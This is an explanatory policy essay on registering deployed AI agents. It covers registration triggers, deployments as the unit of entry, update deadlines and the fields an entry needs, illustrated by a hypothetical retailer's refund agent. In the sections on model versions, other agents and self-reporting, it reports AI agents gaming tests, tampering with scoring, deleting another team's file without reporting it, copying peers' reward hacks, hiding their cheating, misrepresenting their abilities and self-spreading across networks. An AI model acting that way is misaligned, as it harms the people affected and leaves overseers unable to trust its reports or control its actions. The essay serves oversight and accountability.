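Blycha and colleagues want every agent registered when it is created, because a later entry would not show who authorised what the agent had already done. They compare agents to companies, cars and ships. A company cannot trade until it registers, and an unregistered car may not use public roads. Registration ensures that a known person answers for any damage, though it doesn't prevent every accident. They also warn against delay, since every agent that starts work without an entry adds to the number that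 nobody can trace.

**One option is to register only agents that could cause serious harm.** McKernon and colleagues (2024) took this position on models, proposing a minimal register, without licences or mandatory standards, for models more capable than those then in use. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib prefer a general duty to register agents, but they also describe a lighter version that would cover finance, health care, critical infrastructure, and settings such as roads, where an agent can hurt people who never chose to deal with it. They point out that banks must already check their customers' identity more strictly than coffee shops do.

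**Without a central register**, each organisation would list its own agents and produce the list when an authority asked. EU legislators chose this approach for personal data when they replaced the duty to notify authorities of processing with a duty to keep records of it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for banks. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Each bank would describe its agents in a standard format, which it could do cheaply from its own documents and settings. The proposal does not rule out a central register, but it would work without one.

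#### Burden, coverage and self-exclusion

Registering every agent could produce an enormous list. At BNY, a US bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. If each employee spent half an hour registering one agent, the total would be 10,000 hours. Software could fill in most of the form, because the platform already records how each agent is set up. But the authority would still have to search 20,000 entries from one bank to separate the dangerous agents from those that only summarise documents.

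A narrow register costs much less to keep. With internal inventories, the authority doesn't have to pay for a database, but companies save less because finding the agents is probably most of the work.

In theory, a full register has the best coverage. A register limited to finance, health care and infrastructure would leave out the hypothetical retailer's refund agent. An internal inventory should include it, but an official would have to think to ask the retailer for the inventory, as with processing records.

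A narrow register also gives deployers the strongest reason to classify their agents as exempt, as providers can with their systems under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. A duty to register every agent may not solve this problem, because even its supporters limit it to certain activities, and someone would have to decide which activities qualify. Blycha and colleagues would cover agents involved in "consequential activity", and Arbel and colleagues would cover "economically significant actions".

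A deployer could also claim that its software is not an agent. Suppose the retailer's model only scored refund requests, and a fixed rule paid every request above a certain score. The retailer might call this ordinary automation, although the customers and the money would be the same. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes a similar problem with registers of algorithms, which can miss risky scoring systems if their definition of AI excludes fixed rules. One remedy it discusses is to disclose the whole decision-making system instead of the algorithm alone. The retailer would then treat the model, the rule and the refund account as one system.

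The best arrangement is probably for companies to keep an inventory of all their agents and register those with dangerous permissions. The authority could use the register to decide which companies to ask for their inventories, which would help it find agents that a company had wrongly left off the register.

Kevin Werbach, one of Hsu's co-authors, has suggested a different scheme with three levels of registration, which Blycha and colleagues summarise. Basic registration would give an agent only an identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, deployer, data access and autonomy, and would give the deployer some protection from liability. Full registration would add a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. The liability protection would give deployers a reason to register, but it could leave victims with less compensation.

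### Triggers that an inspector can observe

A deployer can argue for a long time about whether its agent might cause serious harm. It is easier to establish what the agent is able to do. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. The scale runs from reading and analysing to moving money, changing access rights and creating other agents. A law could use the riskier classes as triggers, and require registration if an agent can do any of the following:

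- **Move money**, for example by paying a refund or placing an order.
- **Change records about people**, for example by closing a benefit claim.
- **Send messages to outsiders**, such as customers or the public.
- **Run code** on systems that other people depend on.
- **Start other agents**, or give them credentials.

The refund agent meets at least the first and third of these conditions, since it pays refunds and writes to customers.

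Inspectors can check most of these triggers against account permissions and access settings, which companies already use to control their software. Registration should depend on whether the agent can act, even if it never has. A deployer that wants to avoid registration then has to remove the permission, which makes the agent safer, unlike the other ways of classifying an agent out of registration.

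An agent that meets a trigger for registration should be registered even if a human must approve its actions. Hsu and colleagues write that, judged only by their actions, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. They would also classify an agent as handling the task by itself if its logs show that people approve everything by reflex. An agent that prepares transfers for one-click approval should therefore count as able to move money.

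It is harder to decide when running code should require an agent to be registered. Companies use coding agents on a large scale; each week Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. Registering only agents that run code on live systems would exempt those that work only in an isolated test environment, but isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face attack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents coordinated that attack through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Rules for the companies that develop and test frontier models would deal with such tests better than a register of deployed agents.

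Some agents do harm without meeting any of the five conditions. An agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter may never move money, write to anyone or change a record, yet still decide who gets an interview. A sixth condition should cover agents that score or rank people for decisions about jobs, credit or benefits, or similar decisions. Read-only access to medical files or other very sensitive data may also justify registration.

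| Basis for registration | Refund agent | Agent that ranks applicants | An easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Yes | Yes, with the sixth trigger | Remove the permission |
| Size of the model | Only if the model is large enough | Only if the model is large enough | Use a smaller model |
| Sector or use | No, under the EU's list | Yes, under the EU's list | Describe the use differently |
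| Size of the company | Only if the retailer is large enough | Only if the employer is large enough | Run the agent from a small subsidiary |

A threshold based on model size would be simple for the few companies that train models, but most deployers don't know how large their supplier's model is. Small models can also be dangerous. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test is weak evidence about well-defended networks. But they expected models small enough to run on internet-connected household and office devices to be able to do the same by the end of 2026.

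Sector rules can often rely on an existing specialist regulator, but that regulator may not cover agents. According to Hsu and colleagues, US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models. Company size is the weakest basis for registration, because a business with ten employees can run thousands of instances.

### How many agents are there?

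Once the law says which agents to register, someone has to count them. Arbel and colleagues show why this is hard with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

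It is unclear how many agents took part. All the copies might count as one agent because they began identical, or as many because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why agents are hard to count:

- **Swarms.** An agent can make many copies of itself, which may or may not act as a unit.
- **Mixed models.** Agents built on different companies' models can work together on one task.
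- **Gradual replacement.** A deployer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one after another until nothing of the original is left. This is the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces every plank.
- **Short lives.** One instance may last for seconds and another for years.
- **Copying.** Someone can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. It may then be unclear which copy is the original agent.
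- **Hidden goals.** Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its model, and two agents that behave alike may be pursuing different ones.

The last problem matters because the paper aims for two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identification divides the mass of copies and helpers into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. The paper argues that thick identification is necessary because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

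#### A legal entity behind the agents

They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and its public keys, which let anyone check its digital signatures. An agent making a purchase would sign the request, and the seller's software would check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also record what each key allows, such as purchases of up to $10,000 until a certain date. The law would require agents to register through an A-corp before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check the registry.

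This could work well for thin identification. The agents in the story would have acted through a few registered companies with known owners, even if each agent existed for only a minute.

The argument for thick identification is more speculative. The authors expect the agents in charge of an A-corp to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others would waste the A-corp's money. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single, coherent agents that respond to fines. But an A-corp could do enormous damage before it ran out of money. Its owners would normally have limited liability and lose only what they had invested, although the authors want courts to be quick to make owners pay when they abuse this protection.

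A registry doesn't need to settle what an agent's real goals are. People can already sue the retailer, so a separate A-corp for its refund agent would add little and could even protect the retailer from claims. An A-corp is more useful for a long-running agent that trades on its own account and has no obvious company behind it.

### One entry for each deployment

If the refund agent had the same permissions in all three countries, it would be one deployment. But if it can pay up to €200 in France and €100 in Spain, and can also change a customer's bank details in Portugal, it counts as three. The courier agent is a fourth deployment because it has its own tools and credentials. If another firm runs the courier agent, that firm should register it, and the retailer's entries should refer to it.

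| What the registry counts | Entries | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | Finding everyone who may be affected by a faulty model, if linked to deployments | What each agent is allowed to do |
| Companies | 1 | Knowing whom to sue | Which of the company's agents are risky |
| Deployments | 4 | Choosing what to inspect, and checking an agent's permissions | Which running copy acted |
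| Instances | 14.6 million a year | Finding the copy that made a mistake | Nothing in principle, but the list would be unmanageable |

The table assumes that all four deployments use the same model and that the retailer runs the courier agent itself.

A deployment is the best unit for a registry entry because deployers make their main decisions about risk at that level. Hsu and colleagues chose the same unit for similar reasons, so under their proposal a supplier's description of its product can't replace the deployer's own.

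The retailer's three national entries would be largely identical. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. A registry of agents could similarly allow one shared description with a separate list of permissions for each country.

#### How an instance can carry the deployment's number

Instances still need to be identifiable, but the deployer can do this without telling the registry about each one:

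1. The registry gives the deployment a number.
2. When an instance starts, the retailer's systems check that it has the registered configuration. They issue it a digital certificate with the deployment's number and a serial number of its own.
3. The instance presents the certificate when it contacts a courier. The courier checks it and can look up the deployment in the registry.
4. The retailer and the courier both log the serial number, and the certificate soon expires.

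*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model, a configured agent and a running process, which correspond roughly to a model, a deployment and an instance. Some systems can already give thousands of simultaneous processes their own short-lived certificates without enrolling each one in advance. A certificate proves which process is running, but not that it will behave well.

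Many companies would have to change how their agents log in. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If the refund agent and a stock-ordering agent use the same key, the courier's log cannot show which agent sent a request.

### When an entry has to change

An entry is useful only while it matches the agent. The law should define a material change by facts that a deployer can recognise without assessing risk, and set a deadline for each:

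| Material change | Example | Deadline for updating the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wider permissions | The refund limit rises to €500, or staff no longer approve large refunds | Before the change takes effect |
| New purpose | The agent starts selling insurance | Before the change takes effect |
| New group of people affected | A service for adults opens to teenagers | Before the change takes effect |
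| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Before the change if the deployer chooses it, otherwise within two working days of learning of it |

Hsu and colleagues also say that a new owner, the removal of an important safeguard or a new way of delegating work to other agents would normally invalidate a bank's description. A registry could treat the last two as wider permissions. It could allow five working days to record a new responsible person, since the agent itself stays the same.

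These deadlines are short, but an update would not need approval. The deployer would send the new information and go ahead. For urgent security fixes, the deployer could make the fix first and update the entry on the next working day.

Longer deadlines for updating entries suit slower technology. Under China's limit of ten working days, the refund agent could handle 560,000 conversations after a change before the retailer had to report it. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. If the retailer updated its entry only then, the entry could be wrong for 7.3 million conversations.

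Hsu and colleagues would count a new model only if it could alter the behaviour the bank had tested. This avoids pointless updates, but it relies on deployers' judgement, and they will be tempted to decide in their own favour. A registry should count every new version, provided suppliers give each version a distinct name and announce changes. Software could then send most updates automatically.

An entry should keep its number through all these changes, and each change should add a dated version. An investigator could then see what the agent was allowed to do on the day of an incident, and nobody would have to decide whether it was still the same agent. If the deployer adds a new purpose alongside the old one, the new purpose should get a separate entry.

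Regular confirmation is still worth having for forgotten agents. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a description could expire after a fixed number of days unless the bank confirms it. If the employee who set up an agent had left and nobody responded to the reminder, the authority would know to ask whether the agent was still running.

### Agents that employees build themselves

Registering each of BNY's employee-built agents separately would be wasteful and could hide the main risk. Thousands of agents on a shared platform can have the same access settings. If a template grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same fault, but no single entry would show how many agents had it.

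Hsu and colleagues would therefore have the bank describe the platform once, stating the most that any agent on it can do. The software would have to enforce this limit. The platform would also have to keep each agent away from data its user may not see, and record what each session was allowed to do. If even one agent exceeded the limit, the bank's claim would be false for the whole platform.

A registry could apply this idea by accepting one entry for the platform that states the permission limit and the approximate number of agents. An agent would need its own entry if the company gave it permissions beyond the limit. If the limit allowed agents to pay suppliers, a shared entry would provide too little information, so each agent with that permission should have its own.

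Unofficial agents are a harder problem, and many companies have already discovered them in use. An employee might connect one to a work mailbox with her own password, so its emails would look like hers. The company should still be responsible for the agent because it controls the mailbox. Companies would have less reason to hide a newly discovered agent if they had a short period, such as ten working days, to register it or switch it off. This period should not excuse a company that never looked for unofficial agents.

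### Agents inside bought software

A company can acquire an agent without deciding to. For example, a routine update might add an assistant to its personnel software, with access to every employee's file. The US tax authority's experience with ID.me shows that a customer may not know that a supplier uses AI.

The customer is the deployer and should register the agent, because only the customer knows which data and accounts it has connected. The supplier knows what the software can do, so it should provide most of the entry in a form that the customer can import. The customer then adds the permissions it has given the agent. The supplier should also announce a new agent in advance and leave it switched off until the customer accepts it. If the supplier keeps control of the agent and the customer cannot limit its permissions, the supplier should register it instead and list its customers.

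Large platforms also build agents into their own services. The U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would let the Federal Trade Commission set special terms for these agents if they compete with outside ones. The rule is mainly about fair competition, but a registry also has reason to include these agents, because a shopping platform's own agent can spend a customer's money just as an outside agent can.

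### Agents run by individuals

The AI AGENT Act would cover even people who run an agent only for themselves. If it exempted them, a fraudster could avoid registering by claiming to be a hobbyist. However, covering them would put many harmless people on a government list, and fraudsters would be the least likely to comply.

Most people will probably get their agents from a company. That company could register the service once, and each customer's agent could carry the registration number. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card. A shop can see that the card is valid, while the bank knows who holds it and reveals the name only when the law requires it.

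People who build an agent from an openly available model have no such company behind them. A reasonable rule would exempt them while they use the agent only for themselves, and require them to register it once they offer it to others or use it in a business. Shops and banks could still set low limits for agents without a registration number.

### Agents that create others

Blycha and colleagues want a separate entry for every agent that another agent creates, linked to its creator's entry. The creator's entry would limit how many agents it may start, how many generations may follow, and how long each may run. No new agent could have wider permissions than its creator.

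The limits are sensible, but registering each new agent separately would bring back the problem of listing 14.6 million instances. If a new agent has the same purpose as its creator and no wider permissions, the registry can treat it as another instance, with a certificate that names both its creator and the deployment. An agent with a new purpose or wider permissions is a new deployment, and a person should register it before it starts.

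Deployers should apply the triggers to the whole group. Hsu and colleagues describe three agents, one that collects data, one that prepares a transaction and one that submits it. Only the third can move money, but the other two largely determine where it goes. A company that registered only the third agent would leave out most of the process.

When an agent passes work to another company's agent, each company should register its own agent. The AI AGENT Act would extend the first agent's duties to the second. For example, if a travel company's agent handed a booking to a hotel's agent, both agents would have to protect the customer's data.

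None of this stops an agent from copying itself onto a stolen computer, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system could not prevent it either. An unregistered copy would have trouble only when it tried to buy computing power, receive a payment or use a service whose operator checked for registration.

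## What should each entry record?

A registry entry should include a field if someone outside the company would have a reason to act on the answer and an inspector could show when the answer is false. An answer such as "appropriate security" is too vague for either purpose, but officials can use a refund limit of €200 to decide whom to inspect and can check it against the payment system's settings.

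Registry designers can draw on the lists of fields that researchers have already published for agent products, AI models, and files that help software find agents.

### Three published lists of fields

#### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each. Four fields explain why the agent qualified for the list, and the other 41 fall into six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety. The researchers used only public information, then gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

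No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The share was higher for the eight safety fields, where information was missing in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. Business agents lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents.

| Safety field | Agents with no information, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Known incidents | 22 |
| Testing by outsiders | 22 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
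| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Isolation from other systems | 17 |
| Benchmark results | 15 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Rewards or a procedure for reporting flaws | 8 |

These counts come from a chart. The paper's text gives slightly higher numbers for two of them, 25 for internal safety results and 23 for outside testing. By either count, developers who choose what to publish mostly leave out what an inspector would look for first.

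The Index describes products, and a deployer can set up the same product in many ways. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires human approval by default, but customers can also have agents start automatically and work without approval. A description of the product can't show which option a customer chose. The sample entry that Staufer and colleagues print in full is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has no blanks. It gives the model as "Any Claude model" and the possible actions as "File system, bash commands, MCP", which means files, typed commands and a standard way to connect tools. Both answers are correct for the product, but in an entry for one company's deployment they wouldn't show which model the agent runs on or which files, commands and tools it can use.

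A registry should distinguish "None", "None found" and "Not applicable", as the Index does, so that readers can tell an agent without guardrails from one whose guardrails nobody has described. It should not allow blank fields, but it should accept "none" and "not known". If a deployer admits it doesn't know which accounts its agent uses, for example, inspectors can start there.

#### The model registry proposal

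Under the national registries that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers would report a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its architecture, hardware, security, functions and test results, and how they monitor it after release. Most of this is of little use in an agent's entry. For example, the computing power used to train the hypothetical retailer's model would not show who can get a refund.

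The proposal is more useful as a guide to writing questions. It allows a 10% margin of error for model size and computing power, and 5% for the amount of data, so officials can tell a false number from a rounded one. Developers would choose the types of data from a list, which leaves less room for vague answers. They would have to describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones.

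McKernon and colleagues would initially leave out questions about where training data came from and who owned the copyright, partly because they expected developers to resist strongly enough to delay the whole registry. That may be politically sensible, but choosing fields this way is risky because it could also exclude incidents, the question deployers would probably resist most.

#### Agent manifests

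A manifest is a structured file that describes what a program does and needs, in a form other software can read. The manifest in *AgentHub* must include an identifier, the agent's capabilities, the protocols it uses, its permissions, the software it depends on, its current status, and the kind of evidence that should support its claims. The permissions cover networks, files, tools and data handling. The system checks the file's format before publishing the entry.

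Singh and colleagues describe another format, from the AGNTCY directory, that lists an agent's skills separately from the restrictions on their use, such as a computing budget. A registry needs the same separation, because an agent that can pay refunds of any size poses a very different risk from one limited to refunds of €200.

A format check doesn't show whether a constraint can be enforced. The sample manifest in *AgentHub* lists two constraints for an agent that reviews code, and both fit the format. The agent may not write directly to the main copy of the code, which access settings can enforce. It must also cite evidence for its security claims "when available", which is only a promise.

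| | Staufer and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | *AgentHub* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A product | A model | One version of an agent |
| Who fills it in | Researchers | The developer | The publisher |
| What the agent or model can do | General kinds of action | Functions of the model | Capabilities and permissions |
| Evidence of testing | Whatever the developer has published | The developer's evaluations | Records tied to one version |
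| Changes | A snapshot from the end of 2025 | Checked twice a year | A new version, with a log of its status |

Under all three schemes, someone other than the deployer would normally fill in the entry. A registry of deployments can borrow from these schemes, but the most important answers have to come from the company that set the agent's limits and connected its accounts.

### The fields

An entry needs fourteen fields. Every deployer must answer the required fields, even if the answer is "none". The conditional fields apply only to some agents.

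| Field | Question | Usable answer | Unusable answer | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** (required) | Which deployment is this? | The registry's number, and how the agent shows it to other systems | "Refund Assistant" | Businesses the agent contacts, investigators |
| **Organisation and owner** (required) | Who answers for it? | Legal name, and a named person who can switch the agent off | "IT department" | Investigators, people with complaints |
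| **Purpose** (required) | What does it do or decide? | One or two sentences that name the decision | "Improving customer experience" | The public, inspectors |
| **People affected** (required) | Whom could it harm? | Groups, countries, number a month | "Customers" | Inspectors, researchers |
| **Model, version and provider** (required) | What is it built on? | The exact version, and who decides when it changes | "Latest version" | Officials who organise a recall |
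| **Permissions** (required) | What can it do, and how much of it? | Each action, with a limit per action and per day | "Access to order systems" | Inspectors, businesses the agent contacts |
| **Credentials and accounts** (required) | What do its accounts allow? | Account names and rights, but no passwords or keys | "Service account" | Inspectors, investigators |
| **Other agents** (conditional) | Which agents does it work with? | Their registry numbers | "Various partners" | Investigators |
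| **Human approval** (conditional) | Who checks it, and how often do they disagree? | The step, the number of cases and the share overruled | "Human in the loop" | Inspectors |
| **Evaluation** (required) | Has anyone tested this configuration? | Tester, date, version, number of cases, failures | "Thoroughly tested" | Inspectors |
| **Incidents** (required) | What has gone wrong? | Date, harm and number of people for each serious case | "No major incidents" | Inspectors, other deployers |
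| **Logs** (required) | Can anyone reconstruct what happened? | Events recorded, place, months kept | "As long as necessary" | Investigators |
| **Stopping** (required) | Can someone switch it off? | Method, date of the last test, time it took | "At any time" | Officials who organise a recall |
| **Dates** (required; retirement conditional) | When did it run, and in what form? | Start, last change, retirement | "Ongoing" | Investigators |

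#### Identity, purpose and people

The identifier helps a courier only if the agent shows it. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents gave websites a stable way to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A business contacted by one of those six has no identifier to look up. The entry should state where the identifier appears, for example in the agent's digital certificate.

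The owner named in each entry should be a person with the authority to switch the agent off, since an investigator may need that done at night. The entry should also list a shared phone line or mailbox in case that person is on holiday or has left the company.

A registry could require each entry to describe the agent's purpose in enough detail to distinguish the agent from similar ones, adapting the standard that McKernon and colleagues set for architecture. "Customer service" covers both an agent that gives out opening hours and one that refuses refunds. The entry should name the decision the agent makes and the main rule behind that decision, if there is one.

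The field for people affected should give the number of people in each group as well as naming the groups. If children may use the agent, the deployer should estimate their share of users, as Snap eventually had to do for its chatbot. An estimate within 10% would be accurate enough for an official choosing whom to inspect.

#### The exact version of the model

The best evidence for recording the exact version comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each model cheated.

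Cheating here includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
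| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each entry should record the exact model version, because models in the same family can behave very differently. An entry that lists only "Gemini" could refer to a model that cheated in 8% of runs or one that cheated in 63%. The cheating rates of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose names are easy to confuse, differ by a factor of more than three. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so recording only the model family would sort most of the register into three large groups.

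The percentages are imprecise, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. The scenarios do not show how often an agent would cheat when handling refunds. But none of this could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The deployer shouldn't copy the cheating rate into the entry, where it would soon be out of date. Officials can look up the latest results for a version themselves.

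The entry should list every model the agent uses, and only the deployer can reliably provide that list. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between models from different providers. An agent may also switch to a cheaper model for easy tasks or to a backup when its usual model is unavailable.

#### Permissions and accounts

The most important field in an agent's entry is its permissions, but the EU's database has no field for them. A usable description of a permission states the action, its target and a numerical limit, as in "pay refunds to the card used for the order, up to €200 each".

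The entry also needs a daily limit for all instances combined. Without one, the retailer's €200 limit could still allow a total of €8 million a day. Many companies may never have set a combined limit, and a manager who has to record that there is none might decide to set one first.

The entry should list accounts separately from tools because an account can allow more than the tool that uses it. Suppose the retailer's search tool opens only the orders of the customer in the conversation, but its account can read every order. Only the tool's code then protects the other customers' orders, and a fault in that code could expose them all. Software can compare the account's rights with the tool's and flag the difference.

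The deployer should name each account the agent uses and say whether other agents use it too. The entry should never include passwords or keys, which would make the registry a target for thieves. For an agent that operates a browser as a person would, the list of logged-in accounts is the best available description of its permissions.

#### Other agents

An agent's behaviour can depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

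Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen any submissions before. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

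The field should therefore cover agents whose work the deployment reads, as well as those it can call. Suppose the retailer rewards its agents for closing complaints quickly, and one instance closes them without answering. If instances share case notes, others could learn to do the same. An investigator would need to know which agents had read those notes.

These experiments used tasks with automated checks, so the figures may not apply to customer service. But they show that low scores for models working alone, such as those from Gray Swan, are weak evidence of how the same models would score in a team.

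#### Human approval and the overrule rate

Companies often describe human approval as their main safeguard, so an entry should show whether it works. The deployer should name the steps that need approval and say whether one approval also covers later actions. Staufer and colleagues recorded both for the products they studied, but not how often people refused approval.

Each entry should record the overrule rate, which is the share of checked cases in which a person rejected or changed what the agent proposed. It should also give the period, the typical time per check, and the number of cases checked, since a rate of zero means much more over 12,000 cases than over 12.

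The benefits office employee who reviews 300 recommendations a day might reject only six of the 6,000 reviewed in 20 working days, a rate of 0.1%. The rate could be that low because the agent is excellent or because the employee has stopped reading. If the typical review takes eight seconds, an inspector has good reason to visit.

The law should not set a minimum rejection rate. Staff could meet it by rejecting a few good recommendations each week, which would harm applicants and make the figure worthless. A check by another AI agent should not count as human approval, although the deployer can list the reviewing agent in the field for other agents.

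#### Evaluation and incidents

An evaluation should cover the whole agent, including its instructions, tools and accounts. A test of the model alone cannot reveal that the retailer's search tool opens the wrong customer's order. Only four of the agents or agent systems that Staufer and colleagues examined had their own safety documents. Developers published no internal safety results for most agents, and most published evaluations covered only the underlying model.

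*AgentHub* has a good format for this evidence. Each record belongs to one version of the agent and includes the method, inputs and results, so that others can repeat the test. A registry entry needs only a summary with the date and version. If the deployer later changes the model, software can warn readers that the test covers an older model.

The registry should accept "not tested" as an answer. A small company may not have tested its agent, and if it could not register without a test, it would have a reason to invent one.

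The form needs a severity threshold for reporting incidents. The Reward Hacking in the Wild website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 41% of them negligible (no real damage), 38% minor (a recoverable loss), 17% significant (hard to recover from) and 3% severe (irreversible or critical harm). Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post complaints online are not a representative sample, but the scale is simple enough for a registry to use.

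Deployers could describe each incident in the top two classes and give only a total for the others. By the website's figures, they would have to describe about a fifth of incidents. They should have to state how much money was lost and how many people were affected, which would make it harder to play down an incident. Deployers that answer "none recorded" should also describe how they look for incidents, because a company that doesn't look could give the same answer.

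#### Logs, stopping and dates

An investigator needs to know which events the deployer logs, where the logs are and when it deletes them. A retailer might keep refund records for two years but delete conversations after six months to protect customers' privacy, and the entry should include both periods. The deployer should also state whether the agent can edit its own logs.

Product documents are a poor source for registry entries. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that 12 either gave users no way to monitor usage or only warned them when they reached a limit. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell whether a customer could follow an individual task.

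Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could work without supervision, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once. If the retailer had to shut down all its agents to stop refunds, it might hesitate for hours.

A retailer whose agent handles refunds should record a dated test of stopping the agent, including how long it took. The retailer has to stop thousands of conversations, withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and deal with half-finished refunds. The test is much better evidence that it can do this than the statement "The user can stop the agent at any time", which may be true of a coding agent that one person is watching.

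The dates in each entry should work like the status log in *AgentHub*, which records each change with a time and a reason and never deletes an old line. A retired agent's entry should stay on the register, because a customer may complain months after the company switches it off. When the company records the retirement date, it should also confirm that it has closed the agent's accounts.

### What to leave out

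Some familiar questions are missing from this list, and each omission has a cost.

Entries should not include the deployer's overall risk rating. A word such as "medium" is easy to change and hard to disprove, as Snap's assessment showed. Officials can calculate their own rating from permissions, numbers and incidents, using the same formula for every deployer. They would lose the deployer's own opinion unless it appears in an impact assessment.

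An entry could record the agent's level of autonomy, but a list of the steps that need approval is more precise. Staufer and colleagues use five levels, from an agent that a user directs to one that a user can only observe, and Claude Code covers levels one to four, depending on its settings.

**The model's size, architecture and training data** belong in a registry of models, where the developer can report them once for everyone who deploys the model. Recording the exact model version in each agent's entry lets officials connect the two registries.

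All but five of the agents in the Index had documented compliance with some outside standard, usually one for data security or company procedures. Certificates of this kind are of some use to a buyer, but they don't show whether an agent can pay the wrong person.

An entry should leave out the agent's full instructions. This is the most debatable omission, because instructions strongly affect what an agent does. But they may run to many pages and change every week, and a leaked copy could help attackers. The deployer should keep dated copies and hand them over on request. The entry should still record the main rule, such as giving refunds only for late or damaged goods, under purpose.

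The form also has no field for expected benefits. Deployers could easily fill one in, but few officials would act differently after reading that an agent saves time.

### Facts from software, judgements from people

Software can fill in much of an entry. Access settings show what the agent's account may do, the payment system has the refund limits, and the case review system can calculate how often staff overrule the agent. Data taken directly from these systems is more accurate than an employee's memory.

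An agent is not a good source for its own registry entry. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

A small experiment in *AgentHub* supports the same conclusion. It tested a system built to choose the best of eight agents for each of 24 requests. The system ranked the right agent first 83% of the time when it used only written descriptions, but 74% of the time when it also interviewed the agents about their abilities. With interviews, the right agent was in the top three slightly more often, but each choice took 101 seconds instead of less than one. The researchers noticed that agents misrepresented their abilities to get chosen.

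Other answers require judgement. Software can count the retailer's customers and the tests the agent failed, but it can't decide which customers might suffer most from a wrong refusal or whether the tests were realistic. A person should sign these answers so that an investigator knows whom to ask. The owner is the natural choice because they can also switch the agent off.

Signed answers go out of date when the facts change. If the agent's refund limit rises to €500 in May and the owner last signed in January, the registry should show both dates. A reader can then see that nobody has reconsidered the risks since the change.

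### A complete entry

The retailer's entry below covers a single deployment, on the assumption that the refund agent has the same permissions in France, Spain and Portugal. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Deployment 4471-0032, shown in the agent's certificate | Software |
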